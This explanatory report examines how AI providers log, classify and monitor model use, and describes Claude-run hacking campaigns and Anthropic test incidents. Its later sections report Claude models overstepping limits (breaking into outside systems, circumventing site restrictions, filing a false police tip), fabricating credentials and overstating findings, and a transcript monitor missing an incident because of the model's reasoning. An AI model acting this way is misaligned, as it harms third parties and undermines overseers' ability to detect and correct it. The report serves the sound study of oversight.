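# Limits of technical safeguards in deployed AI systems: logging, updates, integration and what providers can see

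## Where safeguards sit in a deployed AI system and who can see its use

A provider is a company, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, that trains large language models and offers them to the public and to other organisations. These models produce text and computer code in response to written instructions. Some people use a model through the provider's own app. Others use it in a product that another organisation has built, such as a bank's help desk or a programming tool. That organisation is the provider's customer (EU law calls an organisation that uses an AI system a "deployer"). The person typing is the end user, who may have no dealings with the provider.

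Safeguards are the technical measures providers use to try to prevent, detect or stop harmful use of a model, or harmful behaviour by the model itself. Providers train models to refuse certain requests, filter inputs and outputs, and search usage records for signs of abuse. How well these measures work after release depends a good deal on factors outside the model: whose machines run it, what those machines record, who reads the records, how a new version replaces an old one, what the customer has built around the model, and whether the provider can see its use at all.

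### The path of one request

Suppose an insurer has built a chat assistant on a provider's model, and a policyholder asks it about a claim. The question first reaches the insurer's software, which contains the integration. The integration is everything the provider's customer, here the insurer, adds around the model, such as standing instructions, policy documents, an interface and perhaps a tool that searches the claims database. The insurer knows more about the policyholder than anyone who handles the question later. It has the account name and earlier conversations, and it may learn what the policyholder did with the answer. It can also run checks that nobody else is in a position to run. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* advises customers to make users log in, limit how much text they can enter, have a person review outputs before anyone relies on them, and give users a way to report problems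 to a human.

The insurer's software then sends the request to the provider's application programming interface (API), the channel through which other programs use the model. The request carries the insurer's credentials, so the provider knows which customer sent it, but not necessarily which policyholder it came from. Customers can attach what OpenAI calls a safety identifier, a scrambled code that stands for one end user, but OpenAI only recommends this. Anthropic also leaves the choice to the customer, but says it can pinpoint violations more precisely when it has the codes. Without them, requests from a thousand policyholders all appear to come from one account.

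The prompt next goes to an input classifier, a smaller automated system that scores it for signs of harm and may block it. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes classifiers that are themselves versions of Claude, the company's model, each prompted or specially trained to spot particular violations. Several can run at once. When a classifier flags a prompt, Anthropic can add instructions that steer the main model's answer away from malware, for example, or, in a narrow set of cases, stop the answer altogether. Because a classifier that scores one request at a time has little other context, someone who splits a harmful job into twenty innocent-looking requests may get all twenty through. Anthropic's classifiers also have to process trillions of tokens (fragments of words) without using too much computing power or interfering with too many harmless requests.

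The model then receives the question along with the insurer's instructions and documents. The safeguard at this stage is its training to refuse requests, which relies only on that text. If a user claims to be a doctor, the model cannot independently confirm it.

An output classifier scores the answer on its way back from the model. According to OpenAI's *Safety checks*, the company sometimes holds back an answer to a suspect user while it runs further checks, and if the answer fails, the user sees none of it. Once an answer has gone out, the provider can no longer follow it. The insurer's software might use it to approve a payment, or the policyholder might paste it into a letter, and the provider may have no record of either.

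Last, the provider's system may keep a log, which is a record of prompts, outputs or actions, or of data about them such as time, account and risk score. Logs let the provider compare requests, which a check on a single message cannot do. Cross-interaction monitoring automatically analyses many requests together, over time and across accounts. Anthropic uses one such method, hierarchical summarisation, to monitor computer use and possible cyberattacks. It summarises individual interactions, then analyses the summaries for each account. An influence operation made up of ordinary-looking posts might show up only at that second stage.

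### Four layers, and the difference between detecting and acting

The checks along this path and the rules behind them form four layers of protection: training, classifiers at the time of use, monitoring of logs, and a usage policy. The usage policy is the set of contractual rules on what customers may do with the model. It differs from the other three layers because a customer can break a contract term that no software enforces. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), called the policy covering the US military's use of Claude "a purely contractual limit", one that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing. The court counted three layers because it treated the automated safeguards as one. This report lists classifiers and log monitoring separately because a provider may have one without the other.

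Preventing harm means stopping an output before anyone receives it. Training and classifiers do this, though imperfectly. Anthropic reported that in tests of its ASL-3 safeguards, a stricter set it applies to more dangerous models, the real-time defences substantially raised the time and skill an attacker needed. Anthropic evidently expects some attackers to make that effort, since it also rewards outsiders who report ways around the defences and hires firms to watch forums and black markets for signs of such workarounds.

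Detection means that someone learns of the harmful use, possibly long after it happened. Acting means changing what happens next, by blocking a user, closing an account or replacing a model. Detection can easily occur without action. For example, a monitoring program may record risk scores on a machine the provider cannot reach, or a customer may discover that its users are getting dangerous answers but be unable to retrain the model.

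OpenAI combines all three functions on its own API. It sorts requests to GPT-5 and later models by risk. If a customer's requests repeatedly reach the high levels, OpenAI returns an error and sends a warning email. If they continue past a deadline, usually seven days, it cuts the whole organisation off from the model. Where the customer has supplied safety identifiers, OpenAI can block one end user instead. Individual blocking currently covers risky or suspicious activity in biology and chemistry, so other misuse has to be detected another way. A blocked person can also return under a new identifier unless the customer prevents people from opening second accounts, which OpenAI asks customers to do but cannot do for them.

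### What OpenAI's API records by default

Monitoring requires records of use, and OpenAI's guide to its handling of API data describes what the company keeps. By default, OpenAI generates abuse monitoring logs of API use and retains them for up to 30 days, or longer if the law requires it or if OpenAI reasonably needs them to protect its services or a third party from harm. The logs may contain prompts, responses and data derived from them, such as classifier scores. OpenAI does not train its models on API data unless the customer opts in.

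A second store, which OpenAI calls application state, holds data that a feature needs in order to work. A saved conversation, for example, stays there until the customer deletes it. The rules vary by function, and audio transcription leaves nothing in either store.

OpenAI's customers can apply for two arrangements that reduce what its abuse logs contain. Modified Abuse Monitoring excludes the customer's content from the logs. Zero data retention (ZDR) is the general name for an arrangement under which a provider does not keep prompts and outputs after processing a request, with stated exceptions. OpenAI's version also excludes content from the abuse logs, and it overrides any instruction from the customer's software to store certain responses. OpenAI must approve each customer for either arrangement. The customer, which still has the text, then becomes responsible for ensuring that its users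 follow OpenAI's policies.

The exceptions run in both directions:

- OpenAI scans images and files for child sexual abuse material as they arrive. If the classifier finds a possible match in an image, OpenAI keeps it for manual review even under ZDR.
- Under a provision called Safety Retention, OpenAI can withdraw ZDR for a particular customer and model where it reasonably needs to investigate or prevent severe risks. It must notify the customer in writing, and it may then keep content that its classifiers flag and have people read it.
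- Some features still store application state when ZDR is on, because they cannot work otherwise.
- If the model calls a tool on a third party's server, that third party's retention rules govern whatever data goes there.

A customer that wants OpenAI to store its data outside the United States generally has to adopt one of the special retention arrangements first. A legal department's decision about where to store data can therefore change how much OpenAI can review later.

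These terms cover storage but don't specify how much of the stored material anyone examines. Thirty days of logs help with slow-moving abuse only if a person or a program reads them within that time.

### Five routes from provider to user

The path described so far applies when the provider runs the model. This is one of five common deployment architectures. A deployment architecture describes where a model runs, who operates the machines and what connections lead back to the provider. The provider can see less of the model's use with each successive architecture in the list.

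In a consumer app, the provider operates everything and deals directly with each account holder. On its own API, the provider operates the model but sees end users only through the customer's product.

The third route is resale through a cloud company. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, offers models from several providers through its Bedrock service. It copies each provider's software into accounts run by its Bedrock team, and the provider has no access to those accounts or to the prompts and logs in them. Microsoft similarly assures customers that OpenAI cannot see the prompts and outputs of the OpenAI models Microsoft hosts, and that these models do not interact with services OpenAI operates. Microsoft itself filters prompts and outputs as they pass through. When its system detects signs of recurring abuse, it may select a sample for automated review, and authorised employees may read further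 where necessary. Some customers can have the human review switched off, though Microsoft acknowledges that detection may then be less accurate.

The cloud company's logs differ by model. Under the terms in AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, AWS keeps only the traffic its classifiers flag for most OpenAI models, but all traffic for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, in both cases for up to 30 days. AWS employees may read flagged Claude traffic. Anthropic receives none of it, but decides which customers can use its models with zero retention, according to AWS's *Data retention*. These terms can change quickly. When Fable 5 appeared on Bedrock in June 2026, customers had to agree to let AWS pass their prompts and outputs to Anthropic, as reported in InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026). AWS (2026) also sells access to Claude through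 a platform that Anthropic operates, with AWS handling the billing and log-in.

A provider that cannot read a model's traffic may still be able to cut off access to the model. On 12 June 2026, three days after the launch, Anthropic asked AWS to revoke every user's access to Fable 5 and its sister model Mythos 5, citing a US government export control directive. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic's other models stayed available. Fable 5 returned to Bedrock on 1 July, according to Classmethod's *Testing the Resumed "Claude Fable 5" on Amazon Bedrock* (2026). Anthropic had to go through AWS, but its request was enough to stop all use, without evidence about any particular user.

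On the fourth route, the customer controls the machines. The strictest form is an air-gapped network, which has no connection to the public internet and so none to the provider. Google Cloud's *About Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped* describes how software gets into such a network. Someone downloads it on a connected machine, carries it across on a portable drive and verifies a checksum, a short code that shows whether the files changed on the way. Nothing in this arrangement sends logs back to the provider.

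The fifth route is an open-weight model, whose provider publishes the trained parameters (the weights) so that anyone can run and alter a copy. OpenAI acknowledged in the model card for gpt-oss, its open-weight model, that it could not add safeguards or revoke access after release, and that some developers would have to rebuild the protections that OpenAI runs around its hosted models.

| Route | Who holds the logs | Who can update the model | Who can cut off access |
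|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer app | The provider | The provider | The provider |
| Provider's own API | The provider, unless the customer has ZDR; the customer, for whatever its product records | The provider | The provider, for a whole customer or an identified end user; the customer, for its own users |
| Resale through a cloud company | The cloud company, for some models; the customer, for its product | The provider supplies a new version and the cloud company installs it | The cloud company, on its own decision or at the provider's request; the customer, for its own users |
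| Customer-controlled or air-gapped network | The customer | The customer, by installing a version the provider supplies | The customer |
| Open weights | Whoever runs the copy, if they keep any | Whoever runs the copy; the provider can only publish another model | Whoever runs the copy, for that copy; nobody can recall the weights |

Most deployed models are static, meaning their weights do not change until someone replaces the model, and they do not learn from the conversations they handle. A provider that runs its own service can still change a good deal around the model, including its classifiers and standing instructions, so it can respond to a new attack without retraining. On an isolated network, even a small fix has to wait for the customer to install it.

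### What practitioners told NIST about monitoring

The table shows who is in a position to monitor a system. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) examines whether those parties do so and how difficult it is. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published it in March 2026 as NIST AI 800-4. The study draws on three online workshops held in April and May 2025 and a review of 87 papers. One workshop had 33 participants from federal agencies, another had 26 invited outside specialists, and the largest had 157 people from model developers, hosting companies, customers, testing firms and universities. Two reviewers sorted the statements from the workshops and papers by theme.

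The result is a collection of expert views. It does not measure how well monitoring works, such as the share of abuse a given system catches. The quotations come from notes because nobody recorded the sessions, and the literature search stopped in June 2025. The collection is good evidence of what practitioners found hard at that time, but weaker evidence of how common each problem was.

Rao and colleagues divide monitoring into six kinds, each with its own question:

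- Functionality: does the system continue to work as intended?
- Operations: does it give consistent service across the machines that run it?
- Human factors: is it transparent to the people who use it, and is its output good?
- Security: where is it open to attack and misuse?
- Compliance: does it follow the relevant laws, standards and directives?
- Large-scale impacts: what does it do to human flourishing more widely?

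Operations and compliance, the headings that include logging and breaches of terms of service, drew a smaller share of the statements in both the workshops and the papers. One participant observed that customers can retrain models to produce child sexual abuse material and that "a lot of orgs are not monitoring for that". A count of statements measures only attention, but it suggests that people have thought less about enforcing usage policies than about, say, resisting attacks.

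The study found that each party sees only part of how an AI system is used. According to earlier research on transparency that the study cites, a provider does not know how people use its model unless the customer monitors that use and reports back. Customers complained that they could not see what outside applications did with their data. Employers may not know which AI services their staff use on personal accounts. Sharing logs would help, but the logs may contain personal data that a company cannot legally hand over without consent, and a provider may have promised its business customers not to share them.

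Fragmented logging makes this worse. In the insurer's case, the record of a single conversation could be split among the insurer's servers, the provider's abuse logs and a third party whose tool the model called. Participants said it was difficult to collect logs from such scattered systems. For AI agents, programs that carry out many steps on their own, delays between machines can make it impossible to capture every agent's state at the same moment.

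Drift is a gradual departure from the conditions or performance that a provider saw in testing. It can occur even if the model stays the same, because requests can change as new users arrive or existing users find new purposes. Participants asked how to notice that a model had gone stale. To measure a decline, a monitoring team needs correct answers to compare with the model's, but in live use those tend to come late, cost a lot or not exist.

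The study does not settle who should monitor, though the question came up several times. Participants asked who was responsible for fixing incidents, how to spare end users the burden of checking, and how anyone could monitor a system inside an air-gapped environment. One asked, "If anything is found, who can act on it?" The provider is at least a candidate when the system runs on its own API, since it can both hold the log and close the account. It can do neither on a customer's isolated network, so any answer there has to come from the customer.

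## Cyberattack campaigns run through Claude: what monitoring caught and when

Anthropic ran the model and kept the logs during two hacking campaigns that it later described publicly. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) describes an espionage operation that used Claude Code, a version of Claude that can write and run code on its own. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (Anthropic, 2026) includes a case study of a campaign that targeted roughly 50 organisations. The attackers used a lead AI agent that delegated tasks to other agents, and they kept stolen credentials from one session to the next.

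| | Campaign disclosed in 2025 | Campaign disclosed in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Activity | Start not given; first confirmed attack at most two weeks before detection | Not given; Anthropic disrupted it between December 2025 and August 2026 |
| Detection | Mid-September 2025 | Not given |
| Disclosure | 13 November 2025 | 10 September 2026 |
| Targets | Roughly 30; a handful of successful intrusions | Roughly 50; Anthropic describes three successes |
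| Share of work done by Claude | 80–90% of tactical work | Not given |
| What led to detection | An alert from an automated system; Anthropic did not specify which | Not given |
| Response | Bans, notices to affected organisations, contact with authorities, improved classifiers | Bans and additional monitoring |

### The 2025 espionage campaign

Anthropic attributes the 2025 campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The targets included large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries. A human operator entered a target, and software the group had built then assigned it to several instances of Claude. These instances mapped the target's network, looked for weaknesses and wrote code to exploit them. When an intrusion succeeded, Claude collected passwords, searched databases and sorted the contents by intelligence value.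 People approved the main steps, such as the move from reconnaissance to attack and the choice of what to steal.

Anthropic's report explains little about how the company noticed the attack, except that its sustained nature triggered detection. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests models for dangerous capabilities, gave Congress more detail on 17 December 2025. According to the hearing transcript, the House Committee on Homeland Security's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026), Anthropic runs several detection systems, including classifiers for cyberattacks and YARA rules, which search for known patterns in text or code. One of these systems raised an alert, and people began investigating immediately.

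Graham did not identify the system, and not all such systems need stored logs. The alert alone is therefore weak evidence that Anthropic needed its logs to detect the campaign, though the investigation that followed is much better evidence that it needed them to understand the campaign.

Graham said Anthropic detected the campaign within two weeks of the attackers' "first confirmed offensive activity", though there may have been earlier activity that Anthropic could not confirm. Committee member Seth Magaziner asked why detection had taken so long. Graham replied that the group was well resourced and had worked hard to hide what it was doing.

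Anthropic spent the next ten days mapping the operation and banned accounts as it identified them. Some accounts could therefore have stayed active for up to 24 days after the first confirmed attack. During this period Anthropic notified affected organisations and coordinated with authorities. It also shared technical traces of the attack with partners, including other AI companies. It then improved its cyber classifiers and began prototyping systems to catch autonomous attacks earlier. It gave no test results showing how much sooner these would have caught the same group.

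The group had already broken into some of its targets by the time of the alert. Anthropic describes one intrusion in which Claude copied password records and created a backdoor, an extra user account through which the attackers could return. There was also evidence that the group had passed its access to other teams for longer operations. Anthropic could close the group's Claude accounts, but only the victims could remove backdoors from their own networks, so its notices probably helped breached organisations more than its bans did.

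### How much of the work Claude did

The much-discussed 80–90% figure is less precise than it looks. Anthropic derived it from the pace of the operation, the number of requests and patterns of activity, but did not publish the calculation. The full report applies the figure to tactical operations, meaning the individual steps of the attacks, while Anthropic's shorter online summary applies it to the whole campaign, with humans making perhaps four to six important decisions for each target.

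In CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, Jacob Klein, the head of Anthropic's threat intelligence team, said that people had to build the software that directed Claude, and that this was the hardest part of the whole system. A count of tactical steps leaves out that labour. Klein also estimated that the campaign would otherwise have taken a team of about ten people, which may be a more useful measure of what the attackers gained.

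The percentage also doesn't seem to measure time. In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude worked for one to four hours and the human operator for two to ten minutes. Measured by time, the human share would usually be well below the 10–20% that Anthropic estimates. The evidence supports the broad claim that Claude carried out most of the steps once an attack was under way, but it doesn't support treating 80% or 90% as a measurement.

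### The operation against roughly 50 organisations

The people behind the second campaign spoke Chinese and probably lived in Changsha, in Hunan province. Anthropic identified two of them as undergraduates, one of whom was interviewing for a hacking job at a Chinese security company. Anthropic calls the operation espionage but does not say a government sponsored it.

Their lead agent split reconnaissance and later stages of an attack into tasks for many subagents working in parallel. The system saved target lists, stolen credentials, the state of each attack and standing instructions between sessions, so a new session could resume where the last one had stopped. This makes a single session hard to interpret, because a reviewer might see Claude log in to a server with a password and have no way to tell that another agent had stolen it a week earlier.

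Parts of the system ran unattended. Thirteen agents collected public material on a schedule, including pages from US military and government websites. Other agents searched for flaws in security products and network equipment. One such workflow found more than a dozen possible zero-days (flaws unknown to the product's maker) in one month.

The operators took hundreds of megabytes of student data from an education technology company and got into a retailer's live systems. They also retrieved names, phone numbers and home addresses from a government agency in Southeast Asia. Anthropic states in the same account that the operators' hands-on efforts were exclusively against victims in China. Both statements could be true if automated agents retrieved the Southeast Asian records, but Anthropic does not explain the discrepancy.

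Without the missing dates, we can't tell how quickly Anthropic caught this group. The operators spent a month looking for flaws, so at least part of the operation must have run for about that long before the bans. Anthropic also added monitoring to find related activity. It says that, for the report's cases in general, it shared intelligence with authorities and industry partners where appropriate. Its account of this operation doesn't mention notifying the victims or the makers of the products in which the operators had found flaws. Anthropic does mention working with victims in another case in the report, a series of thefts by affiliates of the ShinyHunters crime group.

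### What Anthropic could reconstruct, and what it could not see

Because Claude ran on Anthropic's service, the company could follow the 2025 attackers' work in some detail. Claude had also kept notes for the attackers on the services it had found, the passwords it had collected and the progress of each attack. Investigators used Claude to help analyse the large amount of data.

The usage logs also helped Anthropic attribute the campaign to China. Klein told CyberScoop that they showed the group working mostly from nine to six, taking weekends off and stopping for a Chinese holiday. Working hours are circumstantial evidence, and Anthropic also relied on the attackers' infrastructure and choice of targets. Klein would not disclose all of the evidence.

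These logs are less reliable about what happened on the victims' machines. When an agent runs a command on a remote computer, the provider can see the result returned to the model, but not what an attacker types into that computer directly or what another team does there a month later. Anthropic also found that Claude frequently overstated its findings and sometimes made up data, including credentials that did not work, so anyone who took the logs at face value would count too many successful break-ins. Anthropic says its investigation confirmed a handful of break-ins, but does not explain how.

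The company also acknowledges that it can see only the use of Claude. If the espionage group also used other companies' models, Anthropic's logs would not necessarily show it. The operators of a dating-app fraud described in Anthropic's 2026 report did use other companies' models, for everything except the conversations. Anthropic learned of those models' role and passed its findings to the companies. It also suggests that the 2025 campaign probably reflects how attackers use other advanced models, which is plausible, but it cannot establish this from its own records.

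Stolen credentials can make the records of Claude's use misleading. A lone activist attacked European political parties and media for a month using API keys stolen from Anthropic's customers. That activity appeared in the records under the customers' names.

The number of campaigns that Anthropic never noticed is unknown. In a separate analysis, Anthropic reports that between March 2025 and March 2026 it banned 832 accounts for breaking the cyber-related parts of its usage policy. Automated safeguards and human investigations both contributed to the bans. A detection rate can't be calculated from this count because nobody knows how many abusive accounts were still open. The detailed case studies can't be used to estimate the rate either, because Anthropic chose them as the most notable and novel.

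Anthropic missed at least one operation until an outsider flagged it. A Russian-speaking user in the Central African Republic was using Claude to produce daily propaganda for a local radio station. Anthropic first identified the network after a tip from All Eyes on Wagner, a project that investigates the Russian mercenary group. Anthropic then reviewed the activity, removed the account and built automated detection for similar behaviour.

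### What outsiders can check

Security researchers complained that the November 2025 report gave them little to work with. Kevin Beaumont, a British researcher quoted by CyberScoop, pointed out that it contained no indicators of compromise, which are traces of an attack such as the addresses of the attackers' computers or their tools. He also argued that the attackers used off-the-shelf techniques that defenders could already detect.

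Murray (2025) explains in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* that if an organisation finds published indicators of an attack in its own records, it can infer that the same group attacked it. Because Anthropic's report omitted these indicators, organisations that Anthropic did not contact had no way to find out whether they were victims. Murray contrasts this with a report on Chinese state hacking in which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and its foreign counterparts included detailed indicators.

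Jen Easterly, a former director of CISA, credited Anthropic for disclosing the campaign but could not tell which tasks AI had sped up and which ordinary hacking tools could have done just as well. To judge that, she wanted to see prompts, code samples and failures; indicators of compromise would not have answered her question.

Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology firms, research labs and others that have information-sharing agreements with it, and did not want to release them publicly. This is a reasonable way to help those partners defend themselves, but it doesn't help organisations without an agreement, and the public has only Anthropic's word for what happened.

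Anthropic's online summary at first put the attack's peak at thousands of requests per second. The next day, the company corrected this to thousands of requests, often several per second. The error was large, but outside readers had no data with which to catch it.

The September 2026 report is better in this respect, but not for every case. Anthropic lists indicators for several of the hacking groups, and for one Russian campaign it refers readers to a Microsoft report on the same method of attack. It provides neither indicators nor an outside report for the operation against 50 organisations. Press coverage has not independently confirmed that case. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* relays the company's account.

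The 2025 attackers also may not have been representative. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, told CyberScoop that she found it odd for Chinese state hackers to use a closely watched American service when they had their own private models. She suspected that they wanted to be seen, perhaps to send Washington a message. If so, Anthropic's success in catching them would be weak evidence that it could catch attackers who want to stay hidden. Graham's testimony about the group's efforts at concealment suggests otherwise, but the public evidence is too limited to settle the question.

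Provider threat reports are still valuable evidence. Their basic facts about misuse and account bans seem credible, because a company has little obvious reason to invent a case in which its own product helped steal data. Anthropic's judgements about how much Claude contributed, or how well its monitoring performed, deserve more caution because the company is assessing itself.

### Why two weeks is slow

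Attacks of this kind can succeed within hours. In one example Anthropic gives from the 2025 campaign, Claude went from first scanning a target to exploring its internal systems in one to four hours. Anthropic also reports that a ShinyHunters affiliate used a single stolen developer token to gain full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. Detecting such an attacker after two weeks is too late to protect the first victims, though it may protect later ones.

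Monitoring has more time to catch misuse when the harm builds slowly. Anthropic closed an account behind about 70 fake news websites before they had attracted a real audience, although the network had already published at least 8,913 articles. People who run such operations often use Claude to plan them and write the material before anything goes online. Hackers also prepare, but in the example above all the preparation took place in one afternoon.

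The logs were most useful after the alert, when Anthropic used them to connect accounts, identify organisations to warn and learn what its classifiers should look for. Cases like these are now part of the argument for monitoring across requests even when a customer has zero data retention, as in Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*. To prevent the first theft, though, an automated system would have to recognise the attack and cut off access within a few hours, without waiting for a ten-day investigation. Anthropic was working on earlier detection in November 2025. Its account of the operation against 50 organisations, published ten months later, doesn't give a detection time, so it doesn't show whether detection had become faster.

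## Anthropic's own test logs: incidents recorded but found months later

Between January and July 2026, versions of Claude broke into outside organisations' computer systems in four incidents and sent a false tip to a police website. These events happened during Anthropic's evaluations, the tests it runs to find out what its models can do, not during customer use. A few milder cases came from its own staff's use of Claude.

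Anthropic had as much access to the logs as a provider can have. It set the tasks, ran the model and kept the transcripts, which record each action and the model's written reasoning. No zero-retention agreement or customer's network limited what it could see. Even so, nobody at Anthropic noticed the first incident for about seven months.

### Three searches through the transcripts

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Anthropic began checking its own tests on 23 July. According to its report *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), it stopped all its cyber evaluations that day after finding transcripts in which Claude might have reached the internet. By 24 July it had found three incidents among 141,006 runs, and it disclosed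 them on 30 July.

All three incidents happened during capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a practice machine and retrieve a hidden piece of text. An outside company, Irregular, had built the test environment. Anthropic had told Claude that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left a connection open, and Claude attacked real organisations. In the case with the most serious impact, Claude Opus 4.7 reached a database containing several hundred rows of a company's live data. The two victims Anthropic managed to contact had not noticed the attacks.

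In August, Anthropic was collecting transcripts for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, when it found a batch that the July search had missed. The batch contained a fourth incident, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had gained administrator access to a third party's system and read one person's personal information. SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* notes that Irregular had built this test too. The model had accidentally made its exercise impossible and tried to abandon it eight times, which would have given anyone watching live plenty of warning, but a fault in Anthropic's software kept the run going.

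Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from evaluations unrelated to hacking. A first pass flagged 9.2 million (1.9%), which Claude reviewed. The review found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity.

| Event | Happened | Anthropic found it | Anthropic told those affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 version enters a third party's system | January 2026 | August 2026 | After the discovery; date not given |
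| Earliest of the three incidents disclosed in July | April 2026 | 24 July 2026 | 27 July 2026, for the two organisations it could reach |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 sends a false tip to a police site | 18 July 2026 | 28 September 2026 | 7 October 2026 |

Routine monitoring found none of the four break-ins. Three were discovered because a competitor had disclosed a similar problem, and the fourth because Anthropic was preparing files for an outside evaluator. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company had monitored some high-risk evaluations in real time but had generally run automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts afterwards.

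Sampling works for common faults and badly for rare ones. The four incidents involved seven runs in all. If Anthropic had reviewed a random tenth of its transcripts, it would have had about an even chance of picking at least one of the seven, and a 90% chance of missing the January run. (Anthropic doesn't give the size of its actual sample.)

In April, Anthropic had started a company-wide security drive and temporarily moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, so a shortage of security staff does not fully explain the gap. Anthropic later acknowledged that it had overlooked evaluations in this effort, especially those in third parties' environments.

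### Why the July search missed a batch

The July review relied on an agentic search, in which an AI agent looks for relevant records and decides as it goes where to look next. Anthropic chose this method because there were so many transcripts and it wanted to disclose any incidents quickly. An agent can search a disorderly archive without a complete index, but its report may not show that it left some folders unopened.

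Anthropic doesn't explain exactly where the search failed. However, the 141,006 runs were those in which the company believed Claude could have reached the internet, and the missed batch was not among them. So the mistake was probably in deciding which transcripts to check.

For the larger scan, Anthropic applied the same first test to the whole collection, looking for signs of internet access such as public IP addresses and web addresses. Simple checks like this take little enough computing to run on hundreds of millions of files, but they can't distinguish an attack from a harmless link, so Claude read what the test flagged. Having Claude read everything would have required about 52 times as many reviews. With this two-stage method, however, a transcript with no obvious trace of the internet never gets a close reading.

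The scan found the four known incidents again, which is some evidence that it worked, but this was an easy test because Anthropic already knew what those incidents looked like. The harmful runs were also rare, at about one in 1.3 million flagged transcripts. If Claude had raised a false alarm on one flagged transcript in a thousand, people would have had 9,200 harmless transcripts to check.

### The false police tip and other actions on real websites

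Looking for unexpected internet access is less useful when a test is supposed to use the web. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes several cases in which Claude took actions on real websites that it should not have. It exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms, obtained data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around limits on its web tool.

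Some of these actions look more like clumsiness than determination. According to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, an unreleased model submitted a real government form after the practice copy failed to load or the model accidentally closed it. Claude Haiku 4.5 was told to stop before the final step of another form but submitted it several times because it expected one more confirmation page. In most cases, though, Claude couldn't finish a task as given and worked around a restriction instead of stopping, which Anthropic calls "persistence".

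Anthropic considers the real-world impact minimal and the cases much less severe than the break-ins. It notified the government agencies involved and briefed the White House. It withheld the organisations' names, partly at their request, so outsiders can't check most of its account.

Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026) reports that on 18 July Haiku 4.5 was inventing example tasks and carrying them out on randomly selected web pages. One of the pages was about an unsolved homicide and had a form for tips. The model filled it in, writing that the sender remembered seeing someone who matched the description near a street listed on the page, although the page described no suspect. In its own account, the Philadelphia Police Department said it found the submission in the site's records, marked as spam and never forwarded.

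Search Engine Journal adds that Claude's instructions prohibited logging in and sharing personal information, but not submitting forms. A monitor that only compared the run with its instructions would have found no violation. To catch the tip, a monitor would have had to judge that sample text, though harmless on a shop's feedback page, may mislead a murder investigation.

Anthropic found the submission after 72 days and told the police nine days later. The department called the delay unacceptable. Fortunately, the spam filter worked; otherwise, detectives could easily have followed up a false lead in that time.

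Anthropic began notifying victims of the July break-ins within three days of finding the incidents. In a statement quoted by Infosecurity Magazine, OpenAI acknowledged that AI developers had no clear standard for reporting misaligned behaviour that appears in training, evaluation or deployment, and said it was working on a framework.

### Blocking an action and reviewing it afterwards

Claude relies on other software to submit a form or log in to a server. It writes a request, called a tool call, and the software carries it out. A safeguard can therefore intervene before the software acts on the request.

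After the July incidents, Anthropic built a classifier that looks for aggressive attempts to probe or escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. When it flags either, it blocks the tool call, ends the task and alerts a person. Reviewing stored transcripts, however quickly, can only limit the damage from actions the software has already carried out.

Delayed log review can still help during long runs. The runs behind the four incidents each involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, so a monitor that read the logs even an hour late could have interrupted them. The evaluations lacked the kind of automated alert that exposed the 2025 espionage campaign within two weeks.

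Anthropic tested how its other safeguards would have handled the recorded transcripts of the three July incidents. Two of them block activity as it happens. The cyber classifiers on its released models can end a session, and "auto mode" in Claude Code denies individual actions but lets the model try something else. The third, an offline monitor, reviews transcripts afterwards.

| Safeguard | Claude Mythos 5 incident | Claude Opus 4.7 incident | Internal research model incident |
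|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber classifiers | Would have blocked it | Would have blocked it | Would have blocked it |
| Claude Code auto mode | Would have denied 66% of actions | Would have denied 55% of actions | Would have denied 7% of actions |
| Offline monitor | Flagged about 1% of actions; would probably have missed the incident | Flagged about half the actions during the attack | Would have flagged it, mainly because the model wrote about the harm it had caused |

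The classifiers, which had a perfect score, reacted within the first 7,000 tokens, probably because the instructions described a hacking exercise. Without those instructions, they still flagged more than 40% of the turns in each transcript. This is good evidence that a customer using an ordinary released model would struggle to produce the same attacks. It doesn't solve the problem for evaluations, because the classifiers would also block tests of hacking ability. Anthropic had left them off for that reason.

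The offline monitor's failure on Mythos 5 is more troubling. The model kept writing in its reasoning that it was in a simulation, and the monitor read this reasoning along with the actions. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and ran the monitor again, the share of actions flagged rose from about 1% to about 50%. But the internal research model's actions alone did not trigger the monitor, so hiding the reasoning would have made that model harder to catch. A provider may need to run the monitor both with and without the reasoning.

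Anthropic's staff had also relied too heavily on what the model wrote. In July the company attributed the incidents largely to Claude's false belief that its targets were part of a simulation. In September it said it should not have made such strong claims based on the model's writing. Its researchers had shown separate copies of Mythos 5 the tool call results from the original run, one at a time and without surrounding context. The copies judged 79% of the results to come from real systems. In the original run, the model's reasoning had clearly identified such evidence as real in only about 1% of its actions.

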